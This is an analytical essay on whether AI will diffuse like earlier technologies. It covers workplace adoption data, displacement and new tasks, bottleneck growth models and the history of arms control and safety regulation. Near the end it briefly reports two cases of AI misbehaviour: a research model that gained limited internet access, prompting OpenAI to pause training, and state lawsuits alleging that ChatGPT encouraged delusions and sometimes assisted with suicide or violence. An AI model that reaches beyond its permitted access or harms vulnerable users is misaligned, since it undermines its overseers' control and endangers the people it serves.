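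The two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk in November 2025. It defines strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both groups expect that until strong AGI exists, industries will hand over tasks to AI gradually, as they come to trust the systems and build what they need to use them. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, AI will not be a normal technology.

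So the dispute is less about diffusion than about how strong AGI could be built. *AI 2027* argues that developers can reach it mainly by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build it in a laboratory, because the systems would have to learn from use in the world, and only as fast as that use allows. Someone who accepts the joint statement can apply the history of diffusion to AI up to strong AGI, but needs other evidence to judge when that point will come. A footnote adds that *AI 2027* expects the change to begin somewhat earlier, as systems approach that level.

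The statement also predicts that in early 2029 AI will probably still be unable to discover new science independently. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. If AI systems begin to make such discoveries on their own before 2029, the prediction will fail. Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that their argument never depended on slow progress in methods and should be tested against the later steps.

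### Access: broken for office work

Electric motors, PCs and early internet connections were expensive, which slowed their adoption. Most office workers already own the equipment they need to use a chatbot, and they can type or speak to it without special training, as the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) points out. For these workers, the cost of equipment no longer causes much delay.

It still holds where AI needs a new machine, such as a robot, and to some extent in poorer countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives adoption rates above 50 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore but below 10 per cent in many lower-income economies, although cost is probably not the only reason for the gap.

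Some of the expense has moved from the adopter to the supplier. Private investment in AI in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to Esposito and Zhang. A few large companies can spend this money much faster than thousands of factory owners could rebuild their plants. But if firms begin to run large numbers of agents all day, the price of computing could again constrain adopters.

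### Use: weakened

In Esposito and Zhang's comparison, generative AI has spread through workplaces about as fast as the internet and much faster than the PC. By the second quarter of 2026, seven years after GPT-2, 45 per cent of employed Americans used it for their jobs. The internet reached 42 per cent six years after it opened to commerce, and computers reached 46 per cent sixteen years after the first mass-market PCs.

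The comparison depends on the start dates chosen. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI reached 45 per cent in three and a half years, well ahead of the internet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this way and concludes that AI has spread faster than both the PC and the internet. Even counting from the later start date of 1981, when the IBM PC was released, computers took twelve years. AI is faster than the PC on any reasonable choice of dates, but whether it is faster than the internet depends on whether GPT-2 counts as a product.

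These percentages include people who use AI only occasionally. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports that in late 2024, 27 per cent of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 10 per cent had used it every workday. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports three later series from the same research team, based on workers' own estimates.

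| Measure, United States | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Dividing the second row by the first shows that the average weekly user had help from AI for about 16 per cent of their working time, up from about 14.5 per cent. Most of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from new users. Existing users apparently relied on AI only a little more, although new users probably start slowly and pull the average down. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay cited an estimate that AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of work hours in August 2024. The latest figure is well above that range, but about 94 per cent of work hours still involve no help from AI.

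Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". They showed workers up to ten important tasks from their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. More than 20 per cent of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but the share exceeded 70 per cent in only one occupation in six and for no single task. People who do nearly the same work differ a great deal in whether they use AI, so what AI can do explains only part of who uses it. Clerical workers, for example, use it less than predicted from their tasks, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills.

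Bick and colleagues also found signs that people learn by using AI. Experienced users applied it to more tasks, and workers whose jobs included tasks well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. This fits a model in which learning to use AI takes a one-time effort. If that is right, people will use AI more even if the technology doesn't improve. The need to learn still slows the spread of AI, but less than it slowed the spread of the PC, so this link is weakened.

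### Safety: holds for formal decisions

Safety requirements continue to slow AI where mistakes have serious consequences and someone is held responsible for them. Self-driving cars are the clearest precedent. Bick and colleagues found low adoption in some work that involves care or safety, and they think liability may discourage it. Nothing in the surveys suggests that institutions are now quick to let AI make such decisions.

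Professionals can, however, consult a chatbot without asking permission. The sepsis tool precedent therefore applies to a hospital that wants AI to make decisions, and much less to a doctor who wants a second opinion. Informal use may spread for years before any institution approves it. How much regulation slows AI is separate from how cautious users are, and depends on politics as well as the technology.

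### Reorganisation: holds for most firms, so far

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than their employees have. Esposito and Zhang report a US Census Bureau survey in which 3.7 per cent of firms with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10 per cent did in October 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any part of the business, and the share under this new question rose from 17 per cent to 24 per cent by October 2026. The jump from 10 to 17 per cent reflects the change of question, but adoption grew quickly under both questions.

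A firm can use AI without reorganising anything. It may have just bought some chatbot subscriptions, which is like putting an electric motor where the steam engine used to be. Direct evidence of reorganisation is scarce. *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (Forrester, 2026) reports that only a small minority of companies run AI agents in meaningful production, not counting agents that are little more than chatbots. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares the United States with Europe and finds that adoption is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI. That fits Ding's emphasis on the capacity to absorb a technology, although good management could also be a sign of something else these firms share.

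Companies can reorganise work around AI quickly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, wrote about 90 per cent of its own code, and that some companies now write very little code by hand. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so this change in how programmers work took less than four years.

Few other firms are in the same position. Anthropic is young, its staff understand the tool unusually well, and programmers can test code within minutes, without a regulator having to approve each change. In David's terms, Anthropic was building a new factory, while most companies still have a serviceable old one. Its experience is therefore a poor guide to how fast an insurance company or a hospital will change, but a much better guide to the *AI 2027* argument, which relies on adoption by AI companies. For programming inside those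 companies, the old limit on the speed of reorganisation no longer seems to apply.

Agents may help other firms catch up, but how much they help depends on which parts of the job they can do. Suppose a firm needs 24 months to reorganise, with 15 months spent rewriting software, cleaning up data and redesigning procedures, and nine months spent on trials, negotiations with staff and approval by managers. If agents do the technical work ten times faster, the total falls to 10.5 months, which makes the whole reorganisation only about 2.3 times faster. To go faster, the firm would also have to shorten the trials or let AI make decisions that managers now make. Nobody has yet measured how reorganisation divides between these two kinds of work in ordinary firms, so it is unknown whether capable agents will break this link.

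New firms can avoid the problem because they have nothing to reorganise. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found that, after generative AI was released, 10 to 20 per cent more new firms appeared in the industries where it helps founders most. In the computing era, firms founded in 1978 or later held 42 per cent of the American payroll by 1998. At that rate, if every new firm used a technology perfectly and no old firm changed, the technology would reach about two fifths of employment in twenty years. New firms could grow faster this time if AI gives them a larger advantage, as in the example where every owner rebuilt at once.

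### Output: too early to tell

If workers turned all the time they save into extra work, output per hour would be roughly 2 per cent higher than without AI. This is the total gain so far, not an annual one. Some of the saved time may become leisure, and workers may misjudge how much they save. But the figure leaves out better quality and any work nobody would have attempted without AI. *Mind the Gap* reports that industries with more AI use have had faster productivity growth in both the United States and Europe, but it does not establish that AI caused this.

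A small effect at this stage fits the electrification account, in which gains stay small until firms reorganise. It equally fits the view that AI will never do much for most firms, and the view that today's systems are too weak to show what later ones will do. The figure for Claude Code measures how much of the code AI wrote, not the value of what that code does. We therefore do not know whether reorganising around AI raises output as much as the electric factory did, and we probably will not know until a fair number of ordinary firms have reorganised.

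## Automation: displaced labour, new tasks and bottlenecks to growth

A firm that has reorganised around a new machine still needs people for whatever the machine can't do. In the past this limited the effects of automation in two ways. Most workers who lost tasks to machines eventually found other work, and the tasks machines could not do held back total output however good the machines became. Many economists who expect AI to change wages and growth only gradually rely on one or both of these mechanisms. Both require people to remain better than machines at some important work.

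### Displacement and new tasks

A combine harvester does the work of dozens of farm labourers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect. Two other effects work against it. First, cheaper production raises demand, including for the tasks people still do. Second, the economy creates new tasks, such as repairing harvesters, which people at first do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this second effect the reinstatement effect.

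Total pay equals output multiplied by labour's share of it. In an invented example, an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60. Machines then take over tasks that earned workers 10 of those units, so labour's share falls to 50 per cent. If the machines raise output by 5 per cent, total pay falls to 52.5. With labour's share still at 50 per cent, output would have to grow by 20 per cent to bring pay back to 60. But if output grows by 5 per cent and new tasks raise labour's share to 58 per cent, pay rises to 60.9. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers are therefore the worst for pay, because they displace as many people as much more productive machines would but add little output.

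The effects need not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. They infer the amount of new work from industry data rather than counting new tasks directly, so their estimates are uncertain. Still, the estimates suggest that the creation of new tasks had weakened well before workers began using chatbots.

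The mechanism will carry over to AI only if the economy keeps producing new tasks and people get them. The first condition will probably hold. The second is more doubtful, because it depended on the inability of earlier machines to learn new tasks by themselves, a support factor present throughout the historical record. Engineers had to design a machine for each task, and people did the work until then. An AI system that learned new tasks as quickly as a new employee, and cost less, could do them from the first day. Some jobs would survive because customers want a person, as they do in professional sport, but it is hard to say how many people such jobs could employ.

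### How the slowest task limits the rest

Suppose a report takes ten hours, five to draft and five to check. If AI drafts it instantly and checking takes as long as before, the total time only halves. Most of that gain comes early. An AI that drafts ten times faster than a person cuts the total to 5.5 hours, and one that drafts a hundred times faster saves only another 27 minutes. In general, if machines do a share s of the work instantly and the rest is unchanged, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

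1 / (1 − s)

Economists call the remaining tasks weak links or bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

The usual way to write this for a whole economy is

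Y = (Σ_i a_i Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, Y_i is the amount of task i that gets done, and a_i reflects the task's importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two tasks when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is 0.3 and drafting becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to checking, firms use only about 3 per cent more drafting for each unit of checking, so drafting takes a smaller share of their spending than before. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of the others would still leave output finite. When σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

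### A model fitted to history and carried to AI

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit this function to American data and use it to forecast the effects of AI. They set σ at 0.3, mainly because most studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers find values below 1. They also note that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent even though computers have become vastly more powerful, as a low σ implies.

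In their model, firms give a task to machines once machines become as cheap as workers. The switch itself gains nothing, since at that moment the costs are equal. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving at the task and people hardly do:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, in per cent a year, the estimates are

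1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

Official statistics supply most of the inputs, but nobody collects figures on the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how automated each one was in each decade. Based on its answers, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

They calculate that at least 87 per cent of productivity growth would have disappeared if machines had improved at their actual rate but taken over no more tasks after 1950. Machines would have become so cheap at their old tasks that almost all income would have gone to the tasks people still did, and people were improving slowly. This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement shrinks from 3.6 percentage points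 a year to 0.1, and the 87 per cent figure falls almost to zero.

To forecast, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They keep the investment rate, the set of tasks and σ fixed. They assume that people get 0.5 per cent better at any task each year, a figure they chose by introspection. They also assume that the remaining tasks get harder to automate along a curve fitted to the record since 1950. The main difference between their two scenarios is how fast machines improve.

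| | Machines improve as in private business as a whole | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

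Infinite income is of course impossible, and means only that the model has no limit on growth once machines do everything.

The history behind the slower scenario does not determine where that scenario leads. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task and dwindles if 3 per cent of tasks always need people, but the paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. The same problem arose with the two curves that agreed while machines did less than 30 per cent of the work.

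Whether growth explodes in their central version, where the last human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear, depends on whether a measure of the feedback from ideas to output exceeds 1. It is 0.95 in the slow scenario and 2.06 in the fast one. They give an approximate formula for it,

(0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3

where the automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. ChatGPT's answers imply a rate of 1.7 for private business, and 1.8 would be enough to cross the line. Its estimates can't be that precise, so the record leaves it open whether the economy was heading for an explosion even without AI. Near the line the acceleration is slow on either side, however, so this matters little for the next few decades.

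### Where the displaced workers go

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if AI did all cognitive work with infinite productivity. They assume this work accounts for half of all pay, or about a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, the increase would be just under a fifth.

That figure seems absurdly small, partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed, so the accountants and programmers who lose their jobs add nothing to the remaining two thirds of the economy. But in the report example, the person who no longer had to draft could spend the time checking. If all the resources that AI freed moved to the remaining tasks and worked equally well there, those tasks would have 1.5 times the resources. This would multiply output by a further 1.5, for a total gain of nearly 80 per cent.

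The truth would lie somewhere in between, since an accountant can't become an electrician overnight. A bottleneck holds back growth far more when displaced workers cannot move to it, so a growth forecast needs some view of what happens to them. Jones and Tonetti's dynamic model makes the optimistic assumption that labour moves freely between tasks. It includes new ways to do existing tasks, but not the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe.

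### If AI can do nearly every task

Each additional per cent of work automated speeds up the whole process by more than the last. Automating the first 1 per cent, so that it is done instantly, speeds up the whole by about 1 per cent, but going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles its speed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues on these grounds that if full automation is possible, it is hard to construct a scenario without explosive growth. It allows that slow deployment could spread the effect over a long period.

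Bottlenecks also attract investment. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they accumulate data. In the model, when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms put more of their capital into the tasks with little data, and automation keeps advancing. A bottleneck that can be fixed is unlikely to last if it holds back the whole economy.

Jones and Tonetti's model allows for full automation, so the dispute is mostly about when it will happen. Two of their assumptions seem especially likely to fail for advanced AI. The first is the fitted curve for how hard the remaining tasks are, which describes an era when engineers automated tasks more or less separately. One improvement in a general AI system could lower the cost of doing thousands of tasks by machine. In a selection diagram, this difference would put a selection node at the share of tasks automated, and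 the computer industry's record would not justify removing it, because that industry's machines were specialised too.

The model's other assumption is that research uses the same mix of tasks as everything else, so machines take it over no sooner than nursing or plumbing. AI companies are trying to automate research first. If they succeed, ideas will arrive much faster while people still do most of the physical work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

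Jones argues that a few human tasks are enough to slow everything down. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. These are poor examples of lasting weak links. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that, when exploring research directions, they often ask it to propose what to investigate. Better examples, from Jones and Tonetti, are rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. AI would need capable robots for the first, and perhaps more than that for the second.

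The general equation probably carries over to AI, since an economy with unlimited software would still need food and buildings. The list of weak links and the speed at which it shrinks are much less likely to carry over. A forecaster who accepts the equation can therefore still expect either modest or explosive growth.

### Jobs and pay in 2026

The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if their 2005–2019 growth trend had continued, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, attribute the gap to people firms never hired rather than to layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

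This could be displacement with new work appearing elsewhere. But the 1.5 million is a distance from a trend, so it measures AI's effect only if the trend would otherwise have continued. The report also mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The share of job adverts for entry-level posts is more telling. In the year to June 2026, this share was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, and hardly changed across the broader economy. Even this could partly reflect the slump in technology hiring, which *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) still counts as a rival explanation for graduates' difficulties. The totals also don't show whether the people who missed out on office jobs found others, or what those jobs pay.

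Workers' own reports give a different impression. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 per cent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI. New tasks therefore seem to be appearing, but the percentages represent only about 40 and 75 people. The 3 per cent figure would also leave out people whom firms never hired, because they would have no lost job to report.

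*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found that real wages have grown more slowly since 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily than in others, with no detectable effect on employment. The slowdown was largest among low-paid service workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. This pattern is odd for a technology that mostly does office work, which makes some other cause more likely.

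Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December, and 2026 may be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they fall below half. Displacement would lower labour's share of income, but the share was already falling before generative AI. In the private business data that Jones and Tonetti use, it fell from 67 per cent in 2000 to 58 per cent in 2023, and few firms used AI even in 2023. Earlier automation may explain part of that decline, but the latest fall could be a continuation of the earlier trend.

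### Productivity and research in 2026

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is at the low end of its range over the past two years. This growth rate is closer to the starting rate in Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario than to the 4.2 per cent in their fast one, although they measure income per person. But it is hardly a test of whether weak links limit growth, because AI assists with only about 6 per cent of American work hours. Slow adoption would be enough to explain the figure even if no task were a bottleneck.

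Science offers a better test, because many scientists already use AI heavily. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Respondents reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of this time back into research. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved to physical experiments and checking results.

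A scientist who saves seven hours of a 45-hour week could do about 18 per cent more research if every stage sped up equally. If the laboratory is already at capacity, the same scientist produces more hypotheses but no more discoveries. The survey is consistent with this bottleneck, but it relies on scientists' own estimates, and the companies that ran it sell AI. Discovery could also have sped up despite a longer backlog, if scientists are testing as many ideas as before but choosing them from a better list.

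The delay at the testing stage also varies by field. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof or run a program's tests, so in those fields AI can speed up the checking along with the rest of the work. In biology, a person or machine still has to grow the cells, which takes time.

### Observations that would settle more

In judging whether new tasks make up for displaced labour, the number of new jobs matters less than how long people, rather than AI, keep doing them. Researchers could list the kinds of work that appeared after 2022, such as labelling data for AI systems, and check who does it five years later. If people still do most of it and it employs a growing share of the workforce, the old mechanism is operating. If AI takes over each new task within a year or two, the mechanism has failed, even if surveys keep finding new kinds of job. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data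 isn’t keeping up with jobs* (2026) warns that standard statistics struggle to capture jobs that emerge from new technologies, so researchers would need a separate survey. They would also have to follow the graduates whom firms did not hire, and compare their later earnings with those of earlier graduates.

Total spending on AI is a poor test of weak links, because it can rise simply as AI moves into more tasks. A better test is to follow one task that AI has made much cheaper. Suppose the price of translation falls by 90 per cent relative to other work. If σ is 0.3, firms will buy about twice as much translation relative to that work, and the ratio of their spending on it will fall by about 80 per cent. If they buy sixteen times as much, σ is about 1.2 and the model's main assumption is wrong for that task.

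In laboratories, the useful measure is the time from a hypothesis to a tested result. If it barely changes while AI gets much better at proposing hypotheses, testing is still a bottleneck. If automated laboratories cut it from a year to a month, testing is no longer a bottleneck, and the next question is whether another stage, such as clinical trials, now delays the work. The argument for fast growth holds only if these delays keep disappearing and no new ones of similar length replace them.

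## Competition and institutional response: what drove and restrained past technologies

How fast a technology spreads also depends on whether anyone tries to restrain it. Some people think restraining AI would be hopeless, because a country or company that declines a useful technology falls behind rivals that adopt it. Others are more hopeful, because societies have repeatedly brought dangerous technologies under control through lawsuits, safety standards and regulation. Both mechanisms have operated in the past, but each depended on conditions that AI may not meet.

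### Why rivals adopt technologies they fear

According to a well-known saying in the history of technology, an invention merely opens a door, and people decide whether to go through it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the historian Alex Roland's version to argue that people can resist. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, replied that it is "military economic competition that forces us through".

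Dafoe set out this mechanism in 2015. Many groups may ignore a new technology until one of them adopts it and becomes richer or better armed. The others must then copy it or lose territory, customers or influence. In the long run, adopters hold most of the power, whether or not anybody wanted that outcome. Someone looking back may conclude that the technology was bound to spread, when rivalry created the pressure to adopt it.

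The pressure builds faster when the advantage is larger. If a technology raises a country's growth rate from 2 to 3 per cent a year, its economy takes about 70 years to double relative to that of a rival still growing at 2 per cent. If the technology raises growth to 10 per cent, this takes about nine years.

Dafoe argues that competition may explain which technologies whole societies end up with over long periods, while particular choices along the way vary a good deal. The steps of the mechanism also imply that competition has this effect only if the technology gives an advantage in the rivalry, the winners can take something from the losers, and nothing makes all the rivals hold back. The second condition fails for the Amish, who do not own cars but keep their land because American law stops better-equipped neighbours from seizing it.

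*Technological Change and the International System* (2021) tests a similar idea on two centuries of data. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among states, and government policies to promote adoption were related to concerns about foreign competition. This supports the mechanism, but less strongly than the length of the record might suggest, because all countries belong to the same international system. A shift in the balance of power affects them all at once, so its effect can be hard to separate from whatever else was happening at the time.

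### The bomb that neither side would give up

Two rivals may both prefer a world without some weapon and still build it. Suppose each scores 10 if neither builds it and 6 if both do. If only one builds it, that side scores 12 and the other 0. Each side then scores more by building, whatever the other does. An agreement can change this if inspectors are likely enough to catch a cheat. Suppose they do so in time with probability p, after which both sides build. A cheat can then expect

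12(1 − p) + 6p = 12 − 6p

This is less than 10 if p is above one third. But inspectors may also see things unrelated to the weapon, such as where a country is badly defended. If each side loses more than 4 points from this, both would do better in an arms race than under the agreement.

Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) describes how this trade-off affected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of June 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. The plan's first step was a survey of Soviet resources, with no comparable American disclosure, so the Americans could have learned Soviet secrets and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, and that the Americans wanted to see both before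 deciding whether to keep playing. The Soviet Union responded with its own plan within days, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the postwar plans for international control of atomic weapons. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. American officials were not very worried about an arms race because they expected to keep their monopoly for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union could not get enough uranium from its low-grade ore without a revolution in extraction techniques. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

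The race therefore began even though the leading side thought its rival was far behind. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that international control would have needed radically different circumstances. They also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so it is better evidence of how decision-makers behave than of how often such plans fail.

### What later agreements could count

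Later agreements did achieve some restraint. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their nuclear plants. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and in 1991 to make very large cuts in their long-range forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, as Good Authority reports. Both countries announced that they had met the limits by February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

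Nuclear arms agreements were possible because satellites could photograph missile silos and bomber bases, and because making the material for a bomb takes large, specialised plants, which few countries had. The agreements limited the numbers of large objects, which inspectors could count. The inspectors learned little else because nuclear sites stand apart from the rest of the economy. Talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s lacked most of these advantages, and they failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was harmless.

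The two superpowers also had less and less to gain from additional weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack. The arms reductions therefore do not contradict Dafoe's mechanism, because the superpowers gave up weapons that no longer gave them much advantage. Countries such as West Germany and Japan, which could have built a bomb but did not, are better evidence that states can decline a powerful technology, but both had American protection and so risked less by holding back.

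Even these limits lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. The United States withdrew from a treaty on missile defence in 2002 and from the 1987 agreement in 2019. New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally, but the United States did not respond.

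### Rivalry over AI

AI meets the conditions for Dafoe's mechanism at least as well as nuclear weapons did. It is likely to bring both economic and military advantages, and Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which its strategic value would level off.

In 2021 they also listed AI's wide availability as a difference from nuclear technology. That difference has narrowed for the most capable models, which come from a few companies and require enormous data centres. But nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, and inspectors who went inside could learn a company's most valuable secrets. A government might well prefer an arms race to inspections that also revealed the military systems using the same models.

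AI is also much easier to copy than the atomic bomb. In August 1945 the US government published a primer on how it had built the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Soviet engineers still needed four years and a huge industrial effort to make their own. Someone who copies the weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces, has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) points out that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights.

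The United States and China have begun to discuss limits on AI. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). CBS News reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work. The agreement would be very hard to verify because a satellite can't show whether an officer approved a strike, and a government could remove the officer's role by changing its software.

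Two leading AI companies have paused or delayed work on their models despite competition. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably an AI system does what its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

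These pauses are evidence against the crudest version of the rivalry argument, in which no competitor can ever risk stopping. They are a weak test of Dafoe's version because they were short. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its competitors are free to carry on. A company that stopped for a year while others overtook it would provide much stronger evidence.

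### From accidents to rules

Societies can also restrain a technology by correcting it after it has done harm. New York's early power companies hung their wires above the streets. A state law of 1884 required them to bury the wires, but they resisted, partly by obtaining court injunctions. In October 1889 a current killed a repairman named John Feeks in front of a lunchtime crowd, and the public anger that followed helped to overcome the companies' resistance. City workers cut down dangerous wires, and so much of the electricity supply was off that winter that New Yorkers celebrated the new year largely by gas and candlelight.

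Fire insurers had acted sooner because they paid for the damage. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued rules for safe wiring in 1881, and insurers charged less to cover buildings that met them. This gave owners a reason to ask for safe wiring and manufacturers a reason to supply it. The United States had a national electrical code by 1897, eighteen years after light bulbs became available. A year later Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for insurers, published a list of approved fittings.

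Public alarm about electricity sometimes led people toward the wrong remedy. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, blamed electrocutions on his competitors' alternating current and wanted the city to ban it. He opposed burying the wires, although high-voltage wires of either kind were safer underground. Gas companies also encouraged fear of electricity, even though gas lamps caused more fires and deaths.

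Civil aviation shows that correction can become much faster once the institutions exist. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, but the US government did not license pilots or certify aircraft until after the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The industry had asked for the law because fear of crashes kept customers away, so competition for passengers helped produce regulation. When two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress took only two years to pass a law creating a new agency with authority over the country's airspace.

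Correction also depends on finding the right cause. The Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers made changes based on their best guesses about the cause, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a complete fuselage in a tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure, as happens on every flight, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers could now design aircraft to withstand this, and a redesigned Comet entered service in 1958.

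In both industries the harm was visible, and investigators could trace it to a particular wire or crack. The accidents were also small enough relative to society that people could learn from several before they got the rules right.

### How fast institutions are responding to AI

Suppose a country needs ten years after a technology's first deaths to make effective rules, and the harm grows in proportion to use. If use doubles every five years, annual harm will be four times as great by the time the rules are in place, but if use doubles every year, it will be about a thousand times as great. For this reason, Makrehchi argues that AI governance must work at "software speed" and that treaties like those for arms control may be too slow.

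By some measures, governments have responded to AI faster than they did to electricity or flight. According to Tech Policy Press, nine American states sued OpenAI within four years of ChatGPT's release, Florida in June 2026 and eight others that October. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

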